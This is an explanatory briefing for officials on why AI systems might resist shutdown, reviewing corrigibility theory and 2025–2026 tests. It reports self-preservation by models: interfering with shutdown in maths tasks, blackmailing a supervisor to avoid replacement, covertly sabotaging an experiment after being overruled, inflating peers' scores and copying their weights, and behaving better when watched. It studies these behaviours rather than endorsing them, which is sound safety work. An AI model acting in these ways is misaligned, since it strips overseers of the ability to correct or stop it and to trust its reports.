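| It has a reason to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too | No |
| Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal | Yes, but as if nobody will press the button |

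An obvious alternative is to penalise the agent for actions such as deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues reject this because a capable agent might find a method that nobody thought to penalise, as with the trained aversions that Thornley doubts. They compare the approach to adding a refrigerator to a toaster that burns the bread instead of fixing the heating element.

They also point out that "shut down" needs a definition. A system in charge of building machinery might endanger people nearby if it stopped at once, but if it has to dismantle what it has built, part of it must stay on for days. Someone has to decide in advance what "off" means for a system that is halfway through a job, and officials can ask about that without using any mathematics.

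The largest practical obstacle is that both papers assume designers can read and edit the agent's scoring rule. A language model has no such rule, so designers have nowhere to add f.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

A system that learns by trial and error might learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. An interrupted trip earns nothing, so trips outside earn only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owners want the boxes fetched. A robot able to disable its off switch could learn to do that instead.

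Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it ends up behaving as if nobody will interrupt it again. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. An agent using a method called Q-learning judges an action by the best it could do next, so being forced to stop does not count against the action. An agent using another method, Sarsa, judges the action by what it actually did next, so interruptions distort what it learns. They prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property.

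The proof for these methods requires that the agent can get from any situation to any other and that it tries every action in every situation again and again. The first condition fails if a mistake can be permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Because the agent also needs to explore, the button has to fail some of the time early in training and become fully reliable only in the long run.

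Newspapers reported "Safely Interruptible Agents" as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. The paper deals with the harder problem of how to stop an agent from learning to avoid the button. An agent that behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it, like an indifferent one, has no reason to keep the button working.

### Systems that aim to be switched off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes instead to give a system the final goal of being shut down, and to let it reach that goal by doing useful work. If the system gained control of its own off button, it would press it. Goldstein and Robinson see this as a tripwire, because a system capable enough to escape people's control would use that ability to turn itself off without harming anyone.

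A system that prefers to be shut down becomes a problem when it can't reach the button itself. Thornley's theorem also covers this case. An agent that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed, and the easiest way may be to frighten people. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent with too large a reward for shutdown might deliberately do harm to convince its programmers to switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this objection and argue that it is not so serious. Their argument is stronger for a system that can make only small threats. A system that runs a power grid could make threats that people would have to take seriously, and switching it off might itself do too much harm.

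### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a long run in which it finds five facts to a long run in which it finds four. It has no preference between a long run and a short one, so in practice it picks at random. Making one of them slightly better would not create a preference, whereas it would if the agent valued the two equally. In the earlier example of the fact-finding agent, this agent is neutral about all 36 pairs of short and long runs, while an ordinary agent could be neutral about at most six.

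*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that an agent like this, if it meets some further conditions, will ignore how likely it is to run for any given length of time when it compares its options. It acts roughly as you might if you were certain that nothing you did could change your chance of dying at any given moment. You would still have reasons to do other things, but you would have no reason to spend money on a seat belt.

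One of the questions that researchers have since put to language models shows the difference. A model has to summarise a legal case and can do better work if it runs for longer. It can also spend time on a script that makes a long run more likely:

| | Chance of short run | Score if short | Chance of long run | Score if long | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write the script | 65% | 3 | 35% | 9 | 5.1 |
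| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 75% | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script, but a length-neutral agent does not, because writing it would lower the score by 2 points whether the run is short or long.

To train this kind of neutrality, researchers put an agent through the same situation many times without letting it remember its earlier choices, and pay it less for run lengths it has already chosen. In each round the reward is

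reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

Here c is what the agent collected and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run have the same basic reward. The round number is i, k is the number of available lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant below 1. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, an agent that chose a long run in the first round gets about 0.95 times the basic reward for a long run in the second, and about 1.05 times for a short one. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose at random.

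Thornley and colleagues first tried this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, with simple agents in a single small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The agents collected coins, and each grid had a button that postponed shutdown. Conventionally trained agents always made the same choice about the button in a given grid, which gave them a neutrality score of 0. Choosing two lengths equally often would score 1. The length-neutral agents scored about 0.75, roughly what an agent would score by choosing one length 79% of the time and the other 21%.

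They also collected 74% of the coins available in the time they had, compared with 64–67% for the conventional agents. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that acting partly at random kept these agents from memorising the training grids.

The figures to use for language models are in the October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The researchers reran their experiments with larger models after finding that the order of the answer options had partly driven some of their earlier results. They trained four openly available models on written multiple-choice questions about when to be shut down and how well to do a task. After training, the models were far more neutral about how long they ran, and they still chose the better piece of work almost every time. On questions unlike those in training, such as the one about the legal case, they gave something up to influence shutdown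 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models with conventional training, and 17 to 27 points less often when there was little to gain by it.

This is encouraging, because the training carried over to a kind of question the models had not practised. But ticking "do not take the action" in a written exercise is very different from leaving a shutdown command alone during a real job. The researchers plan tests with agents that operate computers. They also acknowledge that making neutrality robust might be as hard as giving a system the right goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because run length is simple to observe and therefore to reward accurately.

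### The cost in performance

Thorstad, who objected to the shutdown theorems, also objects to the remedy. The agents score well because the measure of usefulness compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. In a grid where the agent can collect 2 points in the default time, or 4 if it presses a button for more time, a conventional agent presses the button and gets 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet both get the maximum usefulness score. If the longer run were worth 100 points, the averages would be 100 and 51, and the gap would keep growing without limit as that value rose.

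Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying tax, they would be better off keeping the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Running for longer is often better for everyone, and an agent that ignores this will do worse work. Thorstad calls the loss a safety tax and thinks developers may be accepting it because they have overestimated how likely systems are to resist shutdown.

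Thornley replies that a neutral agent can still be useful in the ordinary sense. The agent chooses at random between run lengths when it can fix the length outright. In most real situations it can't, because an operator or an accident might end the run at any time whatever the agent chooses, so it picks the option that does best across the possible lengths. In the legal example, neutrality lowers the agent's expected score from 5.5 to 5.1 points, or about 7%. People can also make up some of the loss by giving an agent more time when the work warrants it.

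The reply seems right for an agent with an attentive operator. It is weaker for one that works alone for days, because an agent that never makes an effort to keep running may not make an effort to avoid a crash either. The reply is also untested so far. Cullen and colleagues agree that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness and leave testing that to future work. A ministry might accept a 7% loss in measured usefulness for an agent that can change the settings on its own servers, but see no point in accepting it for one that can only draft letters.

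### A rule is not a demonstrated property

Cullen and colleagues note that most designs for accepting shutdown are hard to build with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents. Meanwhile, developers have begun to write rules that require their models to accept shutdown, such as Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026.

A rule like this gives the people who train a model a goal and gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. But it describes what the company wants the model to do, and only tests can show whether the model does it.

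In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 such tests on seven current models. They inserted a stop request partway through a recorded task and gave the model a way to check that the request came from its operator. The models failed to comply in about 1% to 4% of cases, depending on the task type, and no model complied every time in every scenario. Some confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, saying they had work to finish. These rates are low enough to be tolerable in most office software, but they are incompatible with a promise that a model *will* stop, which is how a rule is worded and how an official is likely to understand it.

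When a company cites its rule on accepting shutdown, an official can ask how many times anyone has tested whether the model complies, in what situations, and how often it failed. It also helps to ask whose requests count, because a model that stops for any stranger is easy to sabotage. Orseau and Armstrong did not want just anyone to be able to interrupt an agent at any time.

### How much of the problem is solved

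In January 2026 Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick told the House of Lords that, as she understood it from ControlAI's briefings, "no technical solution is in sight". She was talking about what AI companies are doing about the risk of extinction (Hansard, 2026). Her judgement is defensible, if gloomy, for superintelligence in general, but it is too sweeping when applied to the off switch. An official who repeats it in that context may be embarrassed when an engineer who has read the literature corrects them. It could also discourage governments from funding work that has begun to produce results.

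A more accurate answer would be:

In simplified mathematical models, researchers know how to remove an AI system's reason to block its off switch, but the best-known method gives the system no reason to keep the switch working. In early experiments, training has made small AI agents and some language models less inclined to influence the timing of their shutdown. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods makes a system in everyday use reliably accept shutdown.

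## What tests of shutdown behaviour in language models found

An agent that gives enough weight to compliance will leave its off switch alone, but no one can work out from theory how much weight a particular model gives it. Since 2025, researchers have looked for evidence by giving language models tasks and then arranging a shutdown. Rates of resistance ranged from almost zero to almost 100%, sometimes in the same model. The differences between the tests with low rates and those with high rates are more useful to an official than any single figure.

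### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Thorstad considers Palisade Research's assessment the most comprehensive so far. Palisade, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran its tests in 2025 and published the paper in 2026. It gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Each model worked as an agent on a computer and had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

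OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the group, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when Palisade did not instruct them to allow it. Thorstad is not surprised, because Palisade had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt that task.

Palisade then added an instruction to comply with a shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer version, which told Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its work, lowered the rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Palisade gave the instruction to allow shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

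One article can therefore report that a model resists shutdown 79 times in 100 and another that the same model resists 7 times in 100, and both can be correct, because a sentence or two of instructions can account for the difference. The higher figure would describe a model given a task and no guidance about shutdown, and the lower one the same model after it was told to allow a shutdown. Readers who saw only the higher figure would overestimate how often a well-instructed model resists, while those who saw only the lower one would not learn how much depends on the instruction.

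Thorstad gives several reasons for caution. The test involved a single task, and nobody would have come to harm if a model had carried on with its maths. Once the models were told to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being less safe than its rivals. These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about catastrophes, but they are less reassuring about ordinary emergencies, because Grok 4 was a commercial product and resisted shutdown in most runs despite a plain instruction to accept it.

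The number of set-ups the researchers tried also matters, because someone who makes enough attempts can probably find a prompt that produces almost any behaviour in a language model. Palisade has said that it found the resistance in roughly the second set-up it tried. That makes a fluke less likely, although readers have only Palisade's own account to rely on.

Palisade tested whether models would obey a request to stop, and it could have ended any of these runs from outside. The models it tested are also old by the standards of December 2026. Biyani and colleagues found low failure rates in current models, but this doesn't establish a trend, because their tasks, instructions and way of counting all differ from Palisade's.

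### Google DeepMind's follow-up

In July 2025 an interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, published Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The team rebuilt Palisade's test from published transcripts and ran it on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times in each of five versions:

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
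|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice might appear and that Gemini must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, with a notice that Gemini will also be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| No instruction about shutdown, but the notice comes only after Gemini has finished the maths | 100% |

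The 7% is the share of runs in which Gemini complied, and is unrelated to a figure of 7 in 100 for resistance. Gemini did not necessarily interfere with the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The team used a much stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything other than immediately running the command as a failure, even if Gemini only looked around first and then complied. In many of the failed runs, it tried to hand in its answers early or save its results, roughly as a conscientious employee would if the building were about to close. Palisade counted only successful interference, which excluded both failed attempts and harmless delays.

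Some of Gemini's failures were misunderstandings. It occasionally stopped issuing commands, apparently because it treated this as the way to accept shutdown. In the third version, the team therefore stated the priority of shutdown and also told Gemini to keep running the command, so the rise from 84% to 100% reflects both changes.

The same clarified instructions worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, or in another 500 in which it would also be wiped and replaced. Both always complied when the shutdown notice came after the maths.

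Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and after 500, as high as about 0.6% (both at 95% confidence). Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work in other tests. It expects that a modified test could make the resistance return, and that many more runs might produce a few failures.

Palisade's clarified instructions had not eliminated resistance. Google DeepMind tried them in its version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's own. Both teams were specialists trying to write a clear instruction to accept shutdown, so a ministry whose staff write their own instructions for an agent shouldn't assume that theirs will work as well as the best ones.

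Gemini's written reasoning also contained signs that it suspected a test. In the version with no instruction about shutdown, 33% of the failed runs included reasoning about whether the notice was part of the real challenge. In the version with an advance warning, the share was 89%, but far fewer runs failed. These shares correspond to roughly 310 and 140 runs out of 1,000, respectively. Another copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample.

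A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. If it treats the shutdown as a puzzle, it may interfere when it would have complied in real work. It may also behave better than usual because it expects observers, which worries developers more. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. This would weaken the evidence from every test of this type.

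### Ambiguity, unfinished work or a survival drive

Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to ambiguous instructions. Gemini had instructions to solve the problems and a notice that it was about to be shut down, but it was unclear which took priority. In the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite an advance warning, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or not losing progress.

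The last version in the table provides the best evidence on whether these models have a survival drive. A model with such a drive would have as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it, but Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting once the work was done. This counts strongly against a powerful survival drive in these models. A weak one could still exist without showing up in the results if the habit of following instructions always outweighed it, a possibility Google DeepMind allows for.

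Palisade does not dispute this. It has said that it never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that it too attributes most of the resistance to something like a push to complete the task. The follow-up therefore does not refute Palisade's position.

The main disagreement is about what the behaviour means for future systems. One commenter on the Google DeepMind write-up replied that a model can have an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown without having a survival drive. On this view, the model avoided shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its task, unless an explicit instruction outweighed that reasoning. Clear instructions fix only the cases they mention, so a model could still use some other harmful shortcut, and developers can't list every shortcut in advance. The commenter also expected this kind of reasoning to become stronger as developers train models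 on longer tasks.

One of the researchers answered by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental reasoning. In the narrow kind, a model infers that a particular shutdown would stop it from finishing a particular task. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought the narrow kind was enough to explain everything in the experiment, and no longer saw the case as evidence for the general kind. The commenter replied that the two are the same reasoning, because a model only has to infer that staying on would help with many tasks instead of one.

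Ambiguity and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations. The unfinished maths explains why the model had a reason to interfere, and the unclear instructions explain why nothing stopped it. The results match the earlier premises, since resistance disappears when shutdown no longer keeps the model from its goal, and also when something the model gives more weight to favours complying. But the researcher is right that a single maths test can't show how widely a model would apply this reasoning.

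Even the narrow kind of resistance, in which an agent resists shutdown only to finish its task, is already a problem for anyone who must guarantee that an agent can be switched off, because every agent an office uses has some task to finish. This kind is easier to deal with, since an operator can instruct the agent that shutdown comes first and save its work automatically, so that little is lost when it stops.

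### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic developed a more dramatic test that gave a model access to a fictional company's emails. In the version that attracted most attention, which Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could work out from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

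In one version, the scenario described the replacement model as more capable than Claude Opus 4 and as sharing its values. Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. This is hard to explain on simple instrumental grounds, because a replacement with the same values should carry on much of the same work, just as a second program could finish the ministry's transfer. The model should therefore have had less reason to avoid shutdown. Either it did not follow that reasoning, or something else was also driving its behaviour.

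Anthropic then tested sixteen models from several companies. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison, it reported that models from every developer had resorted to harmful behaviour "in at least some cases", including blackmail and leaking secrets to competitors. They did so when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Because the models had no other option, the test is useful for finding out whether a model will ever do such a thing, but the rates are a poor guide to how often it would happen in an ordinary office, where an agent facing replacement could complain, ask for more time or hand over its work.

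Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that some of the models disobeyed explicit instructions not to behave this way. Anthropic said at the time that it had not seen this behaviour when customers used Claude.

The tests were partly designed to produce dramatic results. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told a journalist that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". The models did write the threats, but the designers were looking for a memorable failure, so a briefer who presents it as typical behaviour is misusing the result.

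In March 2026 another Google DeepMind study examined how much the earlier results depended on the prompts. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that many of the prompts had stressed the importance of achieving the model's goal. Without that emphasis, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. This fits the instrumental argument, because a model has more reason to avoid shutdown when its goal is treated as more important. The researchers also found that businesses hardly ever use such language in their prompts, which suggests that the alarming rates came from instructions few customers would write.

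### What later training changed

Anthropic has since tried to explain the blackmail and stop it through training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, whether lessons from other training had carried over badly, and whether safety training had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When it was put in charge of an email account, it fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, which includes a lot of science fiction about AI that turns on its makers.

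A related test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, provides some evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training may have linked good behaviour to the Claude character, and the new name may have weakened that link.

The models' written reasoning nonetheless looked instrumental. In one example, a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" and concluded that it should use the affair as leverage. A model could easily be reasoning instrumentally and imitating fiction at once, if the fictional AI it imitates reasons in exactly this way. The difference would not matter much to the supervisor receiving the threat, but it matters a great deal to a developer choosing a remedy.

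Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, measuring its average rate across three tests that covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant in a similar position turning down the harmful option, but this only lowered the rate from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and using a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

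The most efficient training material barely resembled the tests: conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. It matched the 1% result with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

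The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios much like the test, so their scores partly reflect that training. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Opus 4.5 had not been trained on such test-like scenarios, so its zero is better evidence of a real change, but Kutasov and colleagues decline to treat it as a guarantee.

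The experiment with 10,000 examples is a case of the narrow learning that Thornley worried about, and the later experiments show that better training can help a model learn more broadly. An official should ask whether the model had been trained on anything resembling the test before giving much weight to a low score.

A model that no longer blackmails in tests may still fail in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in simulations of high-stakes work. In one simulation, set in an AI laboratory, colleagues overruled the model's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 made a covert change in one run, and the other ten models made none in a combined 200 runs. Other models often intervened without permission but told the team.

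Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they refined the scenario while testing only some of the models. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. It committed covert sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These rates are similar, but there were too few runs to show whether suspicion of a test affected its behaviour.

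### Models that protected other models

In the spring of 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported a form of shutdown resistance that the usual argument does not predict. In the experiment, as Kahn describes it, a model working at a fictional company had to grade another model's performance or manage the files containing its weights. If it did the job properly, the other model would be shut down. Nobody told the first model to prevent this, and the prompts did not stress the importance of its task.

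All seven models in the first version of the study sometimes protected the other model by inflating its scores, interfering with its shutdown or copying its weights to another machine. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the two had previously worked well together. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials, depending on the scenario. The conference version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds an eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5, and reports that models sometimes protected even those that had been uncooperative.

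The behaviour is hard to explain as a means to an assigned goal, because protecting another model made the model fail its task of grading accurately or looking after the files. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know the cause. The possibilities include role-play, patterns copied from human writing about loyalty, safety training on avoiding harm that the models applied too broadly, and a real inclination to preserve other models. In Claude's case, Kahn points to Anthropic's published principles, in which the company tells Claude that it will try to keep the weights of retired models. This might lead Claude to treat deleting a model as a serious matter.

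The models counted as "protecting" others behaved very differently from one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, called them unethical and argued for an appeals process. A supervisor would know about this refusal. Several other models acted secretly, and some graded honestly only when they believed people were watching.

The highest percentages come from the conditions most favourable to this behaviour, in an invented company whose files described the model's relationship with the other model. The researchers also invited the models to reason on a scratch pad described as unmonitored, which may have led the models to suspect a test. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with software that companies use to run real agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. This makes the result harder to dismiss, although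 the situation was still artificial.

Gemini 3 Pro disabled its *own* shutdown in 1% of trials when no other model was present, and in 31% on average when one was. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found a similar jump in a separate experiment with four models, where the rate rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. The four models responded in three ways: overriding the shutdown, refusing openly or complying fully.

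In both experiments, a model rarely resisted when it worked alone and its prompt did not stress its goal. A developer who tested only under those conditions would have missed behaviour that appeared when the files mentioned a colleague. Companies increasingly use one AI system to check the work of another. An official who hears that a second model will monitor the first could ask whether anyone has tested the monitor when a bad report would get the first model switched off.

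### The claims these results support

Evidence from everyday use is much thinner than evidence from tests. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. Rogelberg reports that the think tank found 698 cases in which a system acted against its user's intentions or behaved deceptively or covertly. That is about one case per 260 transcripts, but this figure reflects ordinary use only if the transcripts were a representative sample. The category is far wider than resistance to shutdown.

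From strongest to weakest, the claims that a briefer might base on all this are:

1. Some leading models have interfered with a shutdown in tests, although nobody told them to. Several teams found this independently, using different tasks and models from competing companies.
2. Small changes in a model's instructions or surroundings can greatly change how often it resists. The effects are very large, and they appear in the maths tests, the blackmail tests and the experiments with a second model.
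3. In the maths tests, unfinished work was the main reason for the resistance. Google DeepMind's version with no conflict between task and shutdown is good evidence for this, but it covers only three models and one kind of task.
4. Training can make such behaviour much rarer. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, and a low score may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.
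5. Models in everyday use sometimes resist being switched off. This is plausible, since current models occasionally ignore stop requests in realistic tests, but nobody has published a reliable count from real workplaces.
6. Models have a survival drive. None of the results requires one, and the maths tests count against a strong one.
7. People could not switch off today's models if they tried. These tests give no support to this claim, because none of them tested an external cut-off.

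The first claim alone justifies asking a developer for test results. An official who wants to know whether a model could cause serious harm by resisting shutdown also needs evidence about its abilities.

### METR's judgement of October 2026

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what people intended. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

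METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

This means people could probably stop a July 2026 model that resisted being switched off, because it would not be good enough at resisting. That is a sound reason for an assurance about that model, but not about a much more capable one. The case Anthropic makes in its *Risk Report* (2026) also depends on limited capabilities. Its first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and one limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models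 grow.

METR followed in November with a more thorough study of the use of AI to speed up AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive internal data. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR also estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR warned that it might overstate progress on messier work. Even so, an official who receives a low-risk judgement based on limited capabilities should ask which model it covers and whether the company has since built a better one.

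## Ways of explaining the incentive to officials, and where each overclaims

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, spoke of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library printed the passage in a note for a debate on 8 January 2026, with his assurance that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". According to Hansard, the formal question that Lord Fairfax of Cameron put to the government quoted the warning as "potential future risks", but the speech that followed left out "potential future", which made the danger sound present. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that the warning was not about science fiction scenarios and "focused on responsibility", a word that does not appear in the passage. His reply made the danger sound like a matter of good management.

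Thirteen peers spoke in under an hour. The debate is a useful record of what officials repeat after a briefing, because Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with the speech and Baroness Ritchie credited its policy advisers. Other speakers used phrases that also appear in ControlAI's published advice, though they may have found them elsewhere. The speakers usually repeated a framing, meaning the comparison, story or emphasis used to present a claim, and seldom the argument itself. A framing conveys only some of the premises behind the instrumental argument, which affects what an official will ask next about the off switch.

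### Neither conscious nor evil

García Martínez advises briefers to correct one misconception before they reach their main point: that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. Her explanation is that a system can correctly infer that the strategy its developer intended is not the one that best serves its long-term goals. This removes the villain, but it credits the system with long-term goals, which an official may find just as hard to believe in. In the maths tests, an unfinished list of problems was enough. A briefer could say:

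An AI system can interfere with being switched off without being conscious or hostile. It is enough that a shutdown would interrupt its task, that the system can recognize this and act to prevent it, and that it has no stronger reason to stop.

Careless verbs can make the AI sound like a villain again. In The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, objects that AI companies describe their models in human terms, as though they escape or lie, when any harm goes back to how people built and deployed them. McGraw blames the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, on the environment being "very badly engineered". The complaint about verbs is fair, and a briefer can usually meet it by describing the action, as in "The model sent an email threatening to reveal an affair", which assumes nothing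 about what the model is. The complaint about engineering goes too far if it means that the models' behaviour did not matter, because the models still had to look for the gap that bad engineering had left.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, has a related worry about the phrase "kill switch". In tv3.lt's *Mokslininkai įspėja*, a Lithuanian version of an AFP news agency story, he suggests that the debate may encourage a false belief that the greatest danger is AI developing a will of its own, when people's growing dependence on it is a more concrete danger. Both concerns can be right. Dependence makes shutting down any system disruptive, even one that does not resist.

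### The robot that cannot fetch the coffee

"You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is probably the best-known version of the instrumental argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quoted it from Stuart Russell in 2016. Russell (2019) put it on a slide below the claim that a robot with an objective "has an incentive to disable its own off-switch". In another set of Russell's slides, the robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee and cannot do so if it is dead. It concludes, "Therefore I must disable my off-switch", and the next line involves a Taser.

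An official can learn from the sentence's eight words that a shutdown would keep the system from its goal. It prompts the official to ask what the system would lose by being switched off, which is useful because an operator can often reduce the loss. It also answers people who think that only a machine with feelings would resist. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes Russell's side of an argument with Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher. Russell imagines a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that switches off the person. The robot will press the button, with "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct. Russell is right to call this a simple mathematical observation, because if nothing but coffee counts, even a tiny chance of shutdown is reason enough to interfere.

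The slogan drops the word "only". If the robot gives weight to anything besides fetching coffee, such as obeying the person who sent it, "Therefore I must" no longer follows. The word "dead" makes the joke work, but it also suggests a creature afraid of dying, which Russell was trying to rule out.

Researchers tend to add the conditions back when they use the line among themselves. *no coffee if dead*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, says the line holds "by default", unless someone takes measures to prevent it, and for a system aware enough to understand that being off means the coffee won't arrive. *The Veto Variable* offers briefers a phrase for a reason of unknown strength: "an incentive, not a prediction".

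Russell's remedy can also be overstated. According to the 2019 slide, a robot uncertain of its objective "won't behave this way". That is true in the simple off-switch game, but researchers later found that uncertain machines do not always defer, for example because people's answers can mislead them or because they have information that the person at the switch lacks. An official who hears the slogan and then the remedy could wrongly conclude both that every AI system resists shutdown and that researchers have solved the problem.

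The coffee robot survives with two changes:

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent you from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Its developers have to give it a stronger reason to shut down when told, and then check that it does.

### The worker intent on finishing a job

Some officials will find it easier to picture a person than a robot, such as a conscientious worker who stays after closing time because a report is nearly done. Google DeepMind gives a similar explanation of what Gemini did in the maths tests, calling it "a misguided attempt to complete what it perceives as the primary goal". The comparison conveys a motive without malice and leads to practical questions about whether anyone has told the system that an order to stop comes before the task, and whether it saves its work as it goes.

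The chess comparison also suggests, correctly, that a system's reason to stay on may end when its task is finished. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation (2026)* describes a chess program as having a reason to avoid shutdown *during the game*, which is a more careful claim than saying that it wants to stay on. In the maths tests, the models no longer resisted once they had finished their work.

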